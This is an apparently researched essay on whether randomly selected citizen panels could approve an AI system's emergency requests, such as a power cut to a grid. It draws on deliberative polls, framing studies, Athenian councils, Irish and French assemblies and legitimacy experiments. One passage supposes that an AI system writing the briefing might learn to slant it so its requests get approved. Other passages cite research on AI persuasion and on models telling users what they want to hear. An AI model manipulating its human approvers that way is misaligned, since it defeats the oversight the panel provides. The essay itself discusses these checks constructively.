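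Both polls were far shorter than the one in Dallas. Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the online platform, list two small-group sessions with a combined length of 2.5 hours for the forum on agents. The 535 people assigned to a group spent an average of 1.7 hours in the sessions. They list the same scheduled length for a poll on AI policies, which is presumably the other of these two polls, although they date it to September and report 186 participants. The platform replaces the moderator with software that manages a queue of speakers, displays arguments from the briefing and prompts quiet people to speak. A fault stopped those prompts from being displayed between February 2025 and February 2026, so both polls ran without them.

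### Information, discussion and time

Fishkin and colleagues believe that information achieves little without discussion. They report that when earlier Deliberative Polls separated the two, people who received only information hardly changed their opinions. Partisans who read an unwelcome fact on their own may just argue against it in their heads. In a group, they have to give reasons to people who disagree. The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements, or when those judgements will affect someone's life. Participants in a live vote would have no one to justify themselves to, but they would know that their decision would have real effects, which might make them more careful than respondents to an ordinary poll.

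Other evidence suggests that information plays a larger role. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information than during the formal discussion that followed. But the jury had only a dozen members, and gathering information included visiting the road and hearing witnesses, which is much more than reading a message.

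In a much larger case, South Korea asked a citizens' panel in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) explains that the organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. According to the committee in charge, the share of undecided members fell from 36 per cent to 25 per cent after the materials and to 3 per cent after the session. Among those who had taken a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57 per cent at the start and 59 per cent at both later stages.

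Deliberation therefore helped the Korean panel make up its mind without changing the balance of opinion much. The three-day session included experts as well as discussion, so this effect can't be attributed to discussion alone. The result is partly encouraging for a live vote, since a quick poll of those who already had an opinion would have favoured the same side. But more than a third of the panel had no opinion before deliberating, even though the subject had been in the news for months. People who first hear of a power cut from a phone alert may be even less certain, and they would have to guess or abstain.

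Human moderators and a shared room seem easier to give up. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. These formats require less travel and fewer staff, but people still need hours to talk.

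It is much less clear how much is lost by cutting those hours. The Dallas poll and the AI polls differed in subject, setting and participants as well as length, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of length. Gelauff and colleagues hope that repeating the same deliberation online with different agendas, experts and reading materials will show which parts matter.

Psychologists have tested how time pressure affects moral judgement. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, gave people difficult dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Those who had to answer quickly were less willing to do the harm. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran similar tests with more than 1,400 people in three countries and found no effect of time pressure. These conflicting results make it hard to predict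 whether hurried voters would favour the ventilator patients or the region. The experimenters also told participants exactly what each choice would do, whereas people facing a real alarm need time mainly because they don't know that.

### What fits into four minutes

In the health study that sent questions by text message, half of the answers came within five minutes. If a live vote allows five minutes for members to pick up their phones and three for voting and passing on the result, four of the twelve minutes remain for a briefing. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so they could read at most about 950 words in that time. A 400-word briefing would leave them some time to think.

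Four minutes is long enough to present the main facts and an argument for each side at equal length. The organisers could still draw members at random, and members could still vote in private. If the panel had already met for a weekend, its members would have heard from doctors and engineers, argued about how to weigh a few patients' lives against a region's water supply, and worked through several imaginary alarms. The briefing would then only have to cover which kind of situation had arisen and how it differed from the ones they had practised.

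A live vote would have to omit group discussion, because four minutes divided among 13 people is only about 18 seconds each. On the Stanford platform, the instructions take about five minutes and groups spend another 15 writing questions for the experts, so these two parts alone would take longer than the whole emergency. Software can now combine the questions from dozens of groups within minutes, but experts would still need time to answer them. In Dallas, groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers, but groups in a live vote could not expect a useful reply in time.

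Shortening deliberation harms discussion of values least, because people can have that discussion months earlier. How much risk to a patient is acceptable does not depend on what the intrusion detector displayed this afternoon. But the facts of a particular alarm are available only once it sounds. A panel can prepare for everything except the part of the briefing that covers those facts, which is the part it most needs to question. In the grid example, the AI system requesting permission would normally write that part.

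### Who writes the briefing

A briefing can mislead without containing a false statement. The system could ask members to approve "a six-hour power cut to stop an attack on the region's grid", or to approve cutting off 400,000 people, some of them on ventilators, because of an alarm that has a one-in-five chance of being false. Both accurately describe the same decision, but members would probably answer them differently.

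Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how large such differences can be in a 1981 experiment. They asked respondents to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When it was described to other respondents as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent did.

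In a Deliberative Poll, the advisory committee is supposed to catch this kind of slant. The Industry-Wide Forum needed one because companies that sell AI agents were helping to poll the public about them. A grid operator would also have its own interests, and might exaggerate the danger to avoid blame for a regional blackout or play it down to hide a security failure. An AI system trained to stop intrusions might learn to write whatever gets its requests approved.

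Conversational AI could influence voters more than a fixed text does. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models, including GPT-5. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes, less than the time available in the grid example, yet 44 per cent of participants said the model had changed their views.

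On average, opinions moved in directions similar to those in the original polls, and the travel group showed no such pattern. A short conversation with an AI model that is not trying to win the argument may therefore produce some of the opinion change that a weekend of deliberation does. However, the AI conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged, whereas the original polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

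Those models were instructed to discuss, not to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 models could be with nearly 77,000 people. Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and figures, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Panel members with four minutes could not check the figures, so they would be easy to sway. Giving them a fixed text instead of a chatbot would be safer.

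One remedy is to write most of that text in advance. A committee that includes patients' groups and critics of the operator could agree on a template, with blanks for the number of people affected, the length of the cut, the chance of a false alarm and the milder measures already tried. It could test several versions on random samples and reject any wording that pushed people towards one answer. The template should also give the system's record, such as how many of its last 20 alarms were real. A template would work badly in an unforeseen emergency, and it cannot correct a false number. If the system reports a 5 per cent chance of error when the true figure is 20, even neutral wording will mislead, so the critical numbers should come from a separate monitor.

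An independent opposing brief would help with errors that a template misses. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they had not read, after two AI models that had read it argued for different answers. They were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people without help. But both models could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. An opponent in the grid example would need the same access to the raw sensor data, and voters would need a way to check that its quotations were real.

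Buying a second chatbot from another company may not provide enough independence. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant difference between the six models in how they changed opinions, so two models could easily miss the same problems. Whoever writes the opposing brief should also be free to report finding no serious objection. If every brief had to attack the request, members would learn to ignore the briefs, or would refuse a necessary power cut because both sides sounded equally confident.

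To check whether the wording was deciding the vote, operators could also send the system's brief first to a random half of the panel and the opposing brief first to the other half, and compare the results. With 250 answers in each half, a difference of up to about nine points could be due to chance. A larger difference would suggest that many members were following whichever text they read first, and the rules could then allow only a shorter cut, or none. Operators should keep the exact text each member received, because a later inquiry would need it to judge whether the briefing had misled them.

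## The record of citizen bodies chosen by lot, from Athens to COVID-19

No government seems to have asked a random sample of citizens to approve a pending emergency action by phone, so nobody knows from experience how such a vote would go. But citizens chosen by lot have done public work since ancient Athens, and some of them faced an invasion, rumours of a coup or a pandemic. For a live vote, it matters how fast they worked, how much they could decide and who had given them that power.

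### A council on duty day and night

Athens drew a new Council of 500 by lot every year, with fifty members from each of its ten tribes. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or one of his students wrote in the 320s BC, the Council met every day except holidays and prepared business for the Assembly, a mass meeting open to all adult male citizens. The Assembly could vote only on matters the Council had considered first. Women, slaves and resident foreigners, who together made up most of the adult population, had no part in either body.

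Each tribe's fifty councillors served in turn as the duty section for 35 or 36 days. Envoys and messengers had to report to them first. A new chairman was chosen by lot from the section every day. He kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries and archives for a night and a day, and could never hold the post again. Because the Athenian year had 354 days, about seven in ten councillors would have been chairman. The chairman and a third of the section had to stay in the Tholus, a round building beside the marketplace, so about 17 citizens were on duty at any hour.

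The Athenian night watch is probably the closest thing in history to an on-call panel. Athens avoided slow replies by keeping people in the building and feeding them at public expense. The watch would have been a poor sample, though, since 17 votes give a margin of error of about 24 percentage points and the chairman chose his companions himself. That hardly mattered, because their main job in an emergency was to call larger bodies together.

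Athens also partly answered the objection that people chosen by lot cannot be held to account. The sitting Council examined next year's members before they took office, and all officeholders had to submit accounts afterwards. An official convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes had to repay ten times the sum. Similar checks might deter panel members from selling their votes, but they would not stop an honest member from making a bad decision.

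The Council lost some of its powers after misusing them. It once condemned Lysimachus to death. While he was waiting for the executioner, another citizen rescued him, arguing that only a court could order a citizen's death. The court acquitted Lysimachus, and the people took away the Council's power to execute, imprison or fine anyone without a court's approval. A jury drawn by lot later took over decisions on public building plans because people thought the Council had shown favouritism.

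Aristotle approved of moving judgements from the Council to the people because he thought small bodies were easier to corrupt than large ones. Even 500 people chosen by lot may form friendships over a year that influence their decisions, so lotteries may keep out special interests less well than Guerrero hopes. The Athenians dealt with favouritism over the building plans by holding another lottery, which gives some support to drawing the actual voters for a live vote only when the alarm comes.

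### The night of Elatea

In 339 BC, Philip II of Macedon seized Elatea, a town on the way to Thebes and Athens. Demosthenes recalled in *On the Crown* (330 BC, translated 1926) that a messenger brought the news to the duty section while its members were at supper. They got up at once, and some cleared the stalls from the marketplace while others sent for the generals and a trumpeter. At dawn they summoned the Council, but the citizens had taken their places on the Assembly's hill before the Council could prepare an agenda.

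The duty section reported the news and brought in the messenger to repeat it. A herald asked who wished to speak, and for some time nobody did. Demosthenes then proposed marching to Eleusis, on the road to Thebes, to encourage Philip's Theban opponents. He also proposed that ten envoys decide with the generals when to continue the march and how to conduct the campaign. The Assembly agreed without opposition.

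Demosthenes was defending his own career, so he may have exaggerated the silence before he spoke. He had less reason to invent the procedure, which many of his listeners had seen. By his account, the duty section reacted within minutes, but it only raised the alarm. The next morning, a meeting that every citizen had a right to attend decided what to do about Philip.

Only a fraction of the citizens could fit on the hill. But attendance was not decided by lot, so the vote's authority did not depend on whether those who attended resembled those who stayed at home. The campaign ended the following year in a crushing defeat at Chaeronea, but the decision was no less legitimate for being unlucky or unwise.

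### A false alarm in 415 BC

The Council had acted much faster, and on its own, three generations earlier. Shortly before a fleet left for Sicily in 415 BC, somebody mutilated the stone figures of the god Hermes around the city, and many Athenians suspected a plot against the democracy. Andocides, one of the accused, described the panic in a speech about fifteen years later. He said the Council "had supreme powers at the time", presumably because the Assembly had voted to grant them.

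An informer named Diocleides told the Council that he had seen about 300 men gathering by moonlight. He named 42 of them, including two councillors who were sitting in the room. Peisander, a member of the commission investigating the affair, proposed suspending the ban on torturing citizens, to get every culprit's name by nightfall. The councillors shouted their approval. Their two accused colleagues took refuge at the hearth, persuaded the Council to let them offer guarantors and stand trial instead, and then fled on horseback. After a private discussion, the Council ordered the others arrested and told the generals to call the citizens to arms before dark. Diocleides received a garland and a public dinner as the saviour of Athens.

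Andocides, who was in prison, gave the Council a different account. The Council investigated it, and Diocleides confessed that he had made his story up. The Athenians executed him and released the prisoners. According to Plutarch, who wrote about five centuries later, one informer claimed to have recognised faces by moonlight on a night when there was no moon.

Andocides was on trial for his life when he told this story, and he had a strong motive to present himself as the man who ended the panic. Thucydides, who lived through the period, wrote that nobody ever established for certain who the culprits were. But if the outline of the story is right, the decision took less than a day, and it seems to be the fastest serious decision by a body chosen by lot for which a detailed account survives.

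It is also a discouraging precedent for the grid example, because all the councillors relied on the same witness. The prisoners survived because there was time between the arrests and the executions for the truth to come out. Athens had already put to death some of the men an earlier informer had denounced.

### What Athens left to elected generals

The Athenians elected their military commanders instead of drawing them by lot. In *War Mandates in the Peloponnesian War*, Morassi (2022) writes that the Assembly voted on every expedition and set its aims and resources, but usually left the generals to decide how to achieve those aims. Morassi found detailed instructions in fewer than a quarter of the examples that an earlier historian had collected to show how strictly the Assembly bound its generals.

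In 412 BC, for instance, a Peloponnesian fleet was approaching an Athenian one in the eastern Aegean. His colleagues wanted to fight, but the general Phrynichus refused until he knew how many ships he faced, and the Athenians withdrew. There was no time to consult Athens. By the fourth century the Assembly voted ten times a year on whether to keep the generals in office, so the people who made the fastest decisions had something close to representative consent, and had to keep renewing it.

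The Assembly also delegated power to the Council in 325/4 BC. *Decree about colonising expedition to the Adriatic*, an inscription translated by Attic Inscriptions Online, records a vote to send warships to protect a new colony and Athens' grain trade. If the decree had left anything out, the Council could settle it by its own vote, so long as it did not undo anything the people had decided. The Council's duty section had to hold Council meetings on the jetty until the fleet sailed. This comes close to an advance mandate, because people chosen by lot could fill gaps in the plan at once, within limits the Assembly had set.

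Athens relied on lotteries more heavily than any other city, but never used one to choose who would make decisions during a battle. This does not prove that fast decisions always need elected specialists, since Athens wanted generals with military skill, and a decision about a power cut also involves values.

### Ireland's assembly and the voters

Modern bodies chosen by lot mostly have less power than the Athenian Council. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. It did not choose its own subjects. Carolan (2017) explains in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* that both houses of parliament asked it to start with the Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the constitution in a 1983 referendum. The amendment gave an unborn child a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out almost all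 abortions.

The members spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017. According to 98FM's *Citizen’s Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*, 87 per cent voted against keeping the article in full, and 56 per cent wanted to replace or amend it. In another vote, 64 per cent said abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons.

The law changed only after politicians and voters had acted on the assembly's report. The report went to a committee of elected politicians, which held its own hearings for three months and concluded in December 2017 that the article should be repealed (Houses of the Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report*, 2017). The government then drafted a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion, parliament passed the bill, and in May 2018 voters approved it by 66 per cent to 34. Parliament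 still had to write the abortion law, which took effect in January 2019.

The process took more than two years from the assembly's first weekend on abortion to the new law. Its authority came from parliament at the beginning and from 1.4 million yes votes at the end. The assembly instead gave politicians who had avoided the subject for decades some evidence that the public might accept a change. A bioethicist who works on public deliberation writes in The Conversation that the assembly's recommendations also became a useful source of information during the campaign.

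A later Irish case suggests that the referendum was more than a formality, even though support in the assembly (64 per cent) and in the country (66 per cent) nearly matched. Another citizens' assembly, on gender equality, recommended changing what the constitution says about the family and about women's "life within the home". The government put its own versions to voters in March 2024, and 68 per cent rejected one and 74 per cent the other. Because the wording was not the assembly's, the votes don't prove that its members had misread the public. But if parliament could have enacted such changes on the assembly's recommendation alone, most voters would now live under a constitution they had not wanted.

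### France and the president's promise

The French Citizens' Convention on Climate began with a stronger promise from President Emmanuel Macron, who said he would send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The government set it up in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, and asked 150 randomly selected people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions, in a spirit of social justice, by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals.

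Macron rejected three of the convention's proposals within days, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. Ministers and legislators then changed many of the others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many more routes. Macron also promised a referendum on adding environmental protection to the first article of the constitution, but the National Assembly and the Senate could not agree on the wording, and the government dropped the plan in July 2021.

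The members reconvened in February 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken account of their proposals. Their disappointment is understandable, but the president had made the promise, and under the French constitution he could not make it on parliament's behalf. Legislators who had voted for none of the 149 proposals had no duty to pass them. The convention's influence therefore depended on the goodwill of elected politicians, who could also claim, with some justice, that voters had elected them to change proposals.

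Designers of a live vote would have to settle in advance whether a refusal is binding, because a control room cannot spend a year arguing about it. If 600 of 1,000 citizens refuse a power cut, it must already be clear whether the operator would break the law by going ahead.

### Mini-publics during the pandemic

COVID-19 was the first real test of mini-publics in a modern emergency. Parliaments, city councils, researchers and others in Western countries ran at least 23 mini-publics on the pandemic, 16 of which began in 2020 and seven in 2021. Sixteen of the 23 met entirely online, and the other seven also met face to face. Eight were British, four German and four French.

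These bodies differed in who took part, how long they served and how experts were chosen. In Augsburg, Germany, ten citizens sat on an advisory council with the mayor, five city councillors and six officials. It met once a month for half a year, and after three months new citizens drawn from a pool of volunteers replaced the first ten. In North Macedonia, where many people distrusted the experts, the members named the experts they wanted to hear, while in Bristol an independent advisory group chose the experts. Members of a health assembly in the London borough of Camden began by doing their own research into how the pandemic was affecting their neighbours.

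None of these bodies could order or stop an emergency measure, and nobody has established how much they influenced policy. The clearest links to policy were where public authorities had asked for advice. The Conversation mentions a panel that helped the Scottish Parliament examine COVID restrictions, and the Bristol assembly, which set priorities for the city's recovery. The Conversation found no evidence that the UK government had used the findings of any of the British deliberations. Värttö and Leino (2025), in *Deliberation under the circumstances of acute crises*, acknowledge the difficulties but still see possible roles for citizens at every stage of a crisis.

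One British citizens' jury discussed how hospitals should share out intensive-care beds if there were not enough, a question much like that of the ventilator patients in the grid example. Its members weighed efficiency, vulnerability and equality, and recommended that doctors not take age directly into account. A doctor with two patients and one bed cannot convene a jury, but she could apply a rule that a jury had worked out earlier, if someone with authority had adopted it.

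During the pandemic, officials also guessed what the public would tolerate. The Conversation cites an official report that Britain delayed its first lockdown partly because of a widespread belief that people would not put up with one for long. Most people then complied. A poll of a random sample could have tested that belief within days, although people don't always predict correctly what they would accept.

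### The fastest modern trial

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Rapid, online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* describes the most deliberate attempt to speed up the work of citizen bodies. In May 2020, the British research institute and three partner organisations asked 28 people what would make technologies such as contact-tracing apps acceptable. The organisers wanted to find out whether deliberation could keep pace with policy that was changing daily.

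The online deliberation took three weeks. According to HIS Engage's *Trialling rapid online deliberation to inform public policy*, participants met by video once a week for 90 minutes. One or two experts spoke for ten minutes and answered questions for the rest of the session. Between meetings, participants could read documents, watch recordings and continue the discussion on a website. The participants asked for clear evidence that an app worked, independent review of it, firm limits on the use of personal data, and protection for vulnerable people.

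This appears to be the shortest of the pandemic deliberations with a well-documented timetable, though some of the others may have been quicker. Its speed had drawbacks. The organisers advertised in local online groups and picked just over half of the 54 people who came forward, so the participants roughly mirrored the population but were not a random sample. The organisers could not include anyone who was not already online. Neither the government nor the health service had commissioned the trial, so nobody had to respond to its recommendations. The full report came out on 17 August, about three months after the discussions began.

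The table compares its timing with that of the older cases, measured from the first alarm or meeting to the citizens' own result.

| Case | Time taken | What the citizens did | What made it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 415 BC | Less than a day | Ordered arrests and a call to arms | Emergency powers |
| Athens, 339 BC | Overnight | Raised the alarm and convened the Assembly | The Assembly's vote |
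| Britain, 2020 | Three weeks | Recommended conditions for technologies | Nothing |
| Ireland, 2016–17 | Five months | Recommended a new abortion law | Referendum and legislation |
| France, 2019–20 | Over eight months | Drafted 149 climate proposals | Legislation, for some of them |

Three weeks is 2,520 times as long as the twelve minutes in the grid example. Even the night of Elatea, if it lasted about twelve hours from the messenger's arrival to the vote, was 60 times as long.

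### How well people deliberated under pressure

A crisis might make people too frightened or angry to discuss anything sensibly. Elstub, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *The Resilience of Pandemic Digital Deliberation*, tested this by analysing transcripts from the British trial and from a similar 16-person forum in Wales. They used an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, a standard method of scoring each contribution for features such as relevance, respect and whether the speaker gives reasons.

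In the English group, 96 per cent of contributions were relevant, compared with 81 per cent in the Welsh group. Speakers treated fewer than 4 per cent of one another's demands with disrespect. More than 60 per cent of demands appealed to the common good or to the needs of disadvantaged groups. Speakers found it harder to give reasons and offered none for 29 per cent of demands in England and 15 per cent in Wales.

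Participants expressed emotion about the pandemic or anything else in only about one contribution in twenty. Those contributions were more likely to include reasons, and Elstub and colleagues conclude that emotion was associated with better deliberation. That finding is based on only 14 emotional contributions, so it is weak evidence that fear improves judgement. It still suggests that ordinary people can stay civil and on topic during a lockdown.

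The index's scores for how speakers deal with counterarguments are less encouraging. In England 43 of the 61 contributions rated on this point got the lowest score, and in Wales all 24 did. That score normally means that the speaker ignored counterarguments, so people who are polite to one another may still fail to test one another's reasons.

The study covered 260 contributions from one small group at each forum, and members of the research team had organised both events. The participants had volunteered to discuss COVID policy with strangers, so they were probably more comfortable doing so than most people. Most importantly, they had weeks to think, and discussing data protection on three evenings, even during a crisis, is not much like deciding within minutes whether to cut off a neighbour's electricity.

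### Would a standing body be quicker?

Supporters of citizen deliberation can reasonably answer complaints about speed by proposing permanent bodies. *Deliberating online in a crisis*, by Thompson, McKeon and colleagues, notes that before the pandemic, deliberative events often took months to prepare. A permanent body would have done most of that preparation already. The Conversation proposes having deliberative bodies in place before the next pandemic, with members selected at random and paid for time off work, much like jurors.

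France offers some support for this. The climate convention already had members, staff and a subject when the pandemic came, so it could respond much faster than a body starting from nothing. In early April 2020, less than three weeks after lockdown began, it met online and sent the government about 50 of the measures it had been drafting, as advice for the recovery.

The British trial also spent only 4.5 hours of its three weeks in session, which a standing panel could fit into a single day. Counting only those hours, the trial took about 22 times as long as the grid example allows, rather than 2,520 times. The AI polls of 2025 scheduled 2.5 hours of discussion, which is still more than twelve times too long. A standing body can recruit and train its members in advance, but it cannot start discussing a particular alarm until that alarm sounds.

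Existing standing bodies also work slowly. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council chosen by lot, which meets about once a month and mainly picks topics for other citizens to discuss. Jurors are available at short notice, but they may hear evidence for days before they decide. Athens came closest to round-the-clock readiness, but even its duty section had to wait until morning for a vote on Philip.

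Thompson and colleagues argue that governments should not use urgency as an excuse to leave citizens out. One of their reasons is that a virus, unlike an enemy in war, has no strategy, so openness does little harm. That reasoning applies to a pandemic or a dangerous fault on a power line, but not to the intruder in the grid example, whom a leaked alert could warn.

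## Survey experiments on whether the public accepts such decisions

Almost everyone affected by a live vote would have no part in it. In the grid example, perhaps 1,000 residents would vote, and the other 399,000 would learn later that strangers had agreed to cut off their electricity. Researchers have used survey experiments to test similar questions of perceived legitimacy, which bear on whether those residents would accept the decision.

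In a typical experiment, researchers write several versions of a vignette, a short story about a political decision. The decision is the same in each version, but the body that makes it or advises on it differs. Each respondent reads one version and rates how fair the process was or how willing they are to accept the result. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear difference in ratings must come from the procedure. Many of these experiments focus mainly on losers, the people who wanted the opposite outcome, because winners tend to accept any procedure that gives them what they want.

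### A lockdown extended on citizens' advice

Muradova and Suiter (2022), in *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic*, used this design during a real emergency. In April 2020 they surveyed 1,047 people in the United States and 1,041 in Britain. Everyone read a news item saying that the authorities had extended the COVID-19 lockdown until 15 May. In one version, a citizens' assembly of 1,000 randomly chosen people had recommended the extension after spending five days online with medical experts and economists. In another, a cross-party committee of politicians had recommended it. A third version mentioned an online consultation open to anyone, and the fourth gave no background. Respondents then rated their willingness to comply "for as long as it takes" on an 11-point scale.

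Reading about the assembly did not make people more willing to comply. Their average rating was 0.19 points lower than that of people who read no background, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to a drop of 0.4 points, and an increase is unlikely. Neither the politicians' committee nor the consultation made a clear difference.

The effect depended on how much people already trusted citizens' assemblies. Reading about the assembly lowered willingness to comply from 7.91 to 7.09 among those with the least trust and raised it from 9.36 to 9.61 among those with the most. Muradova and Suiter call these effects modest and warn that they may have had too few respondents to measure them reliably.

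Willingness fell by 0.80 points among the people least in favour of heavy-handed crisis measures, and the drop disappeared among those most in favour. Muradova and Suiter had thought a negative effect possible for reasons that would predict the opposite pattern. People in a severe crisis may want fast, centralised decisions, and a government that stops to convene an assembly might make the danger look less serious, so supporters of strong government should have been put off most. Muradova and Suiter suggest that people who value their autonomy may resent being led by a group they had no chance to join, or may think a risk is smaller when they hear about it from other citizens. Their experiment could not test these explanations.

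The two main explanations have different implications for a live vote. If the delay put people off, a five-minute vote should do less damage than a five-day assembly. If people resented being left out, a live vote would be at least as bad, because an ordinary resident would not know it was happening.

The experiment may also understate an assembly's effect. People who read no background already rated their willingness at 8.76, which left little room for improvement. The respondents were volunteers from an online research platform, younger and better educated than the public. Compliance also matters less for a power cut than for a lockdown, which fails if people go out anyway. The operator can cut the electricity whether or not residents agree, and would need their acceptance only afterwards.

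### How losers judge the procedure

Results from ordinary times are more encouraging. *Process vs. Outcome* (Werner and Marien, 2020) brought together twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In all twelve, respondents thought a process that involved citizens was fairer than one run by representatives, even when the outcome went against them.

Most of those processes were votes open to everyone concerned. According to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome*, only the three Dutch experiments involved people chosen by lot. Respondents watched a cartoon about their own municipality, in which either the council or a forum of 40 randomly chosen residents made a decision. The decisions were whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees, whether to hire more police officers or more social workers, and which of the two to cut. The municipality always did what the forum's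 majority wanted.

Among respondents who did not get the outcome they wanted, the forum raised perceived fairness by 9 points out of 100 in the refugee experiment, 24 in the hiring experiment and 9 in the cuts experiment. Getting the preferred outcome raised ratings by 13, 4 and 9 points respectively. The procedure mattered most when both options were benefits, and less than the outcome when the municipality was deciding whether to house refugees. A power cut imposes a burden, so the forum's 9-point effects are probably a better guide than the 24-point one.

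A process can seem fair to people who still won't accept its result. In *Scaling Up*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) measured perceived fairness and acceptance in an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, where most voters have heard of citizens' assemblies. Respondents said whether they wanted a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, and each then read a story in which the decision went against them. The story varied whether parliament or a referendum had decided, whether a citizens' assembly had advised them, and whether the decision had followed its advice. The table gives average scores out of 10, calculated from the published regression results.

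| How the decision was made | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, against the assembly's advice | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following the assembly's advice | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum alone | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, against the assembly's advice | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum, following the assembly's advice | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Everyone in the experiment was on the losing side of the decision. An assembly made them more willing to accept it, but only if the decision followed the assembly's advice, which meant that the assembly had also opposed them. These people accepted defeat more readily than those whose side the assembly supported before parliament overruled it. A referendum increased acceptance about twice as much as an assembly whose advice was followed. That is some support for having voters approve the rules for emergency power cuts in advance.

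Ignoring an assembly did no harm in the Irish experiment, but it did in Belgium. Van Dijk and Lefevere (*Can the use of minipublics backfire*) surveyed 3,102 people there and found that political support was lower when a government rejected a mini-public's recommendations than when elected representatives decided without one. An operator who cut the power after sampled citizens refused to approve it might therefore face more anger than one who never asked them.

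Germann and colleagues also found that the benefits were mainly among people with little trust in politicians. This is compatible with the lockdown experiment, where the damage was among people who distrusted citizens' assemblies. Some people distrust both, and a new body of strangers would not reassure them. The benefits may also not carry over to the grid example, because the experiments compared assemblies with politicians, while an engineer in a control room would normally decide on an emergency power cut. People who dislike politicians may be quite content to leave that decision to engineers.

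### Members who seem like oneself

A 2019 survey in Northern Ireland suggests that people may trust a body chosen by lot partly because they see its members as like themselves. The 1,018 respondents answered questions about a real one-day assembly in Belfast, where 49 citizens had discussed whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. On average, respondents rated the members 6.1 out of 10 for similarity to themselves in background and experience, and rated politicians 2.5. Each extra point for the members was associated with about 0.6 points more willingness to accept the assembly's result, even after allowing for whether the respondent favoured staying in the UK.

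This was a correlation, so people may see an assembly's members as similar to themselves because they like the idea of an assembly, rather than the reverse. But similarity did not simply mean agreement, since unionists, who want to stay in the UK, rated the importance of including nationalists, who want to leave, at 7.8 out of 10. Respondents seem to have cared most that the members were ordinary people. This helps explain why people defer to a mini-public, though it does not give them the reason Lafont demands for expecting to agree with it.

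Acceptance also depends on how closely the members resemble the public. In late 2022, Irish respondents read a similar story about a basic income that included details of the assembly's make-up. An assembly that closely matched the population made respondents on the losing side much more willing to accept parliament's decision. At least half of this effect disappeared when the share of graduates, or of people who had initially taken the opposing side, was five percentage points too high. When the opposing side's share was 20 points too high, the assembly had no effect on acceptance.

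A live vote could easily have errors of this size. Among early respondents to the web poll of March 2025, the share of graduates was 11 points too high. An operator who published such a figure after a power cut might lose much of the acceptance the vote was meant to bring. Hiding it might keep the public content, but they would not know that the vote had a real fault.

### Advice or power

People are much less keen on citizens chosen by lot when those citizens would have the final say. In a March 2020 survey, more than 14,000 people in 15 West European countries rated the idea of randomly selected citizens making decisions instead of politicians. The average rating was 4.3 on a scale from 0 (a very bad idea) to 10 (a very good one). About 18 per cent chose 0, and 6 per cent chose 10. Support was strongest among people with a low opinion of political elites and among the less educated.

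Some of this support depended on expecting to win. Half of the respondents first saw how many people in their country shared their views on European integration, immigration and social benefits. The more compatriots agreed with them on an issue, the more they favored letting a random group decide it. In the grid example, most people could expect to win until the system picked a district. Residents of that district might then support the procedure less, just when the operator needed their support.

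Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2025), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, used a different method, the conjoint experiment, in the United States, Ireland and Finland. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge imaginary institutions whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. People in all three countries found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy. *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, an earlier conjoint experiment with students, found that they preferred mini-publics that only advise and are as representative as possible.

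Már and Gastil, in *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics*, asked voters in three US states about mini-publics held there. On average, respondents were unsure about them or leaned towards distrust, even though the mini-publics only gave advice. Poorer people, younger people and people of colour trusted them more.

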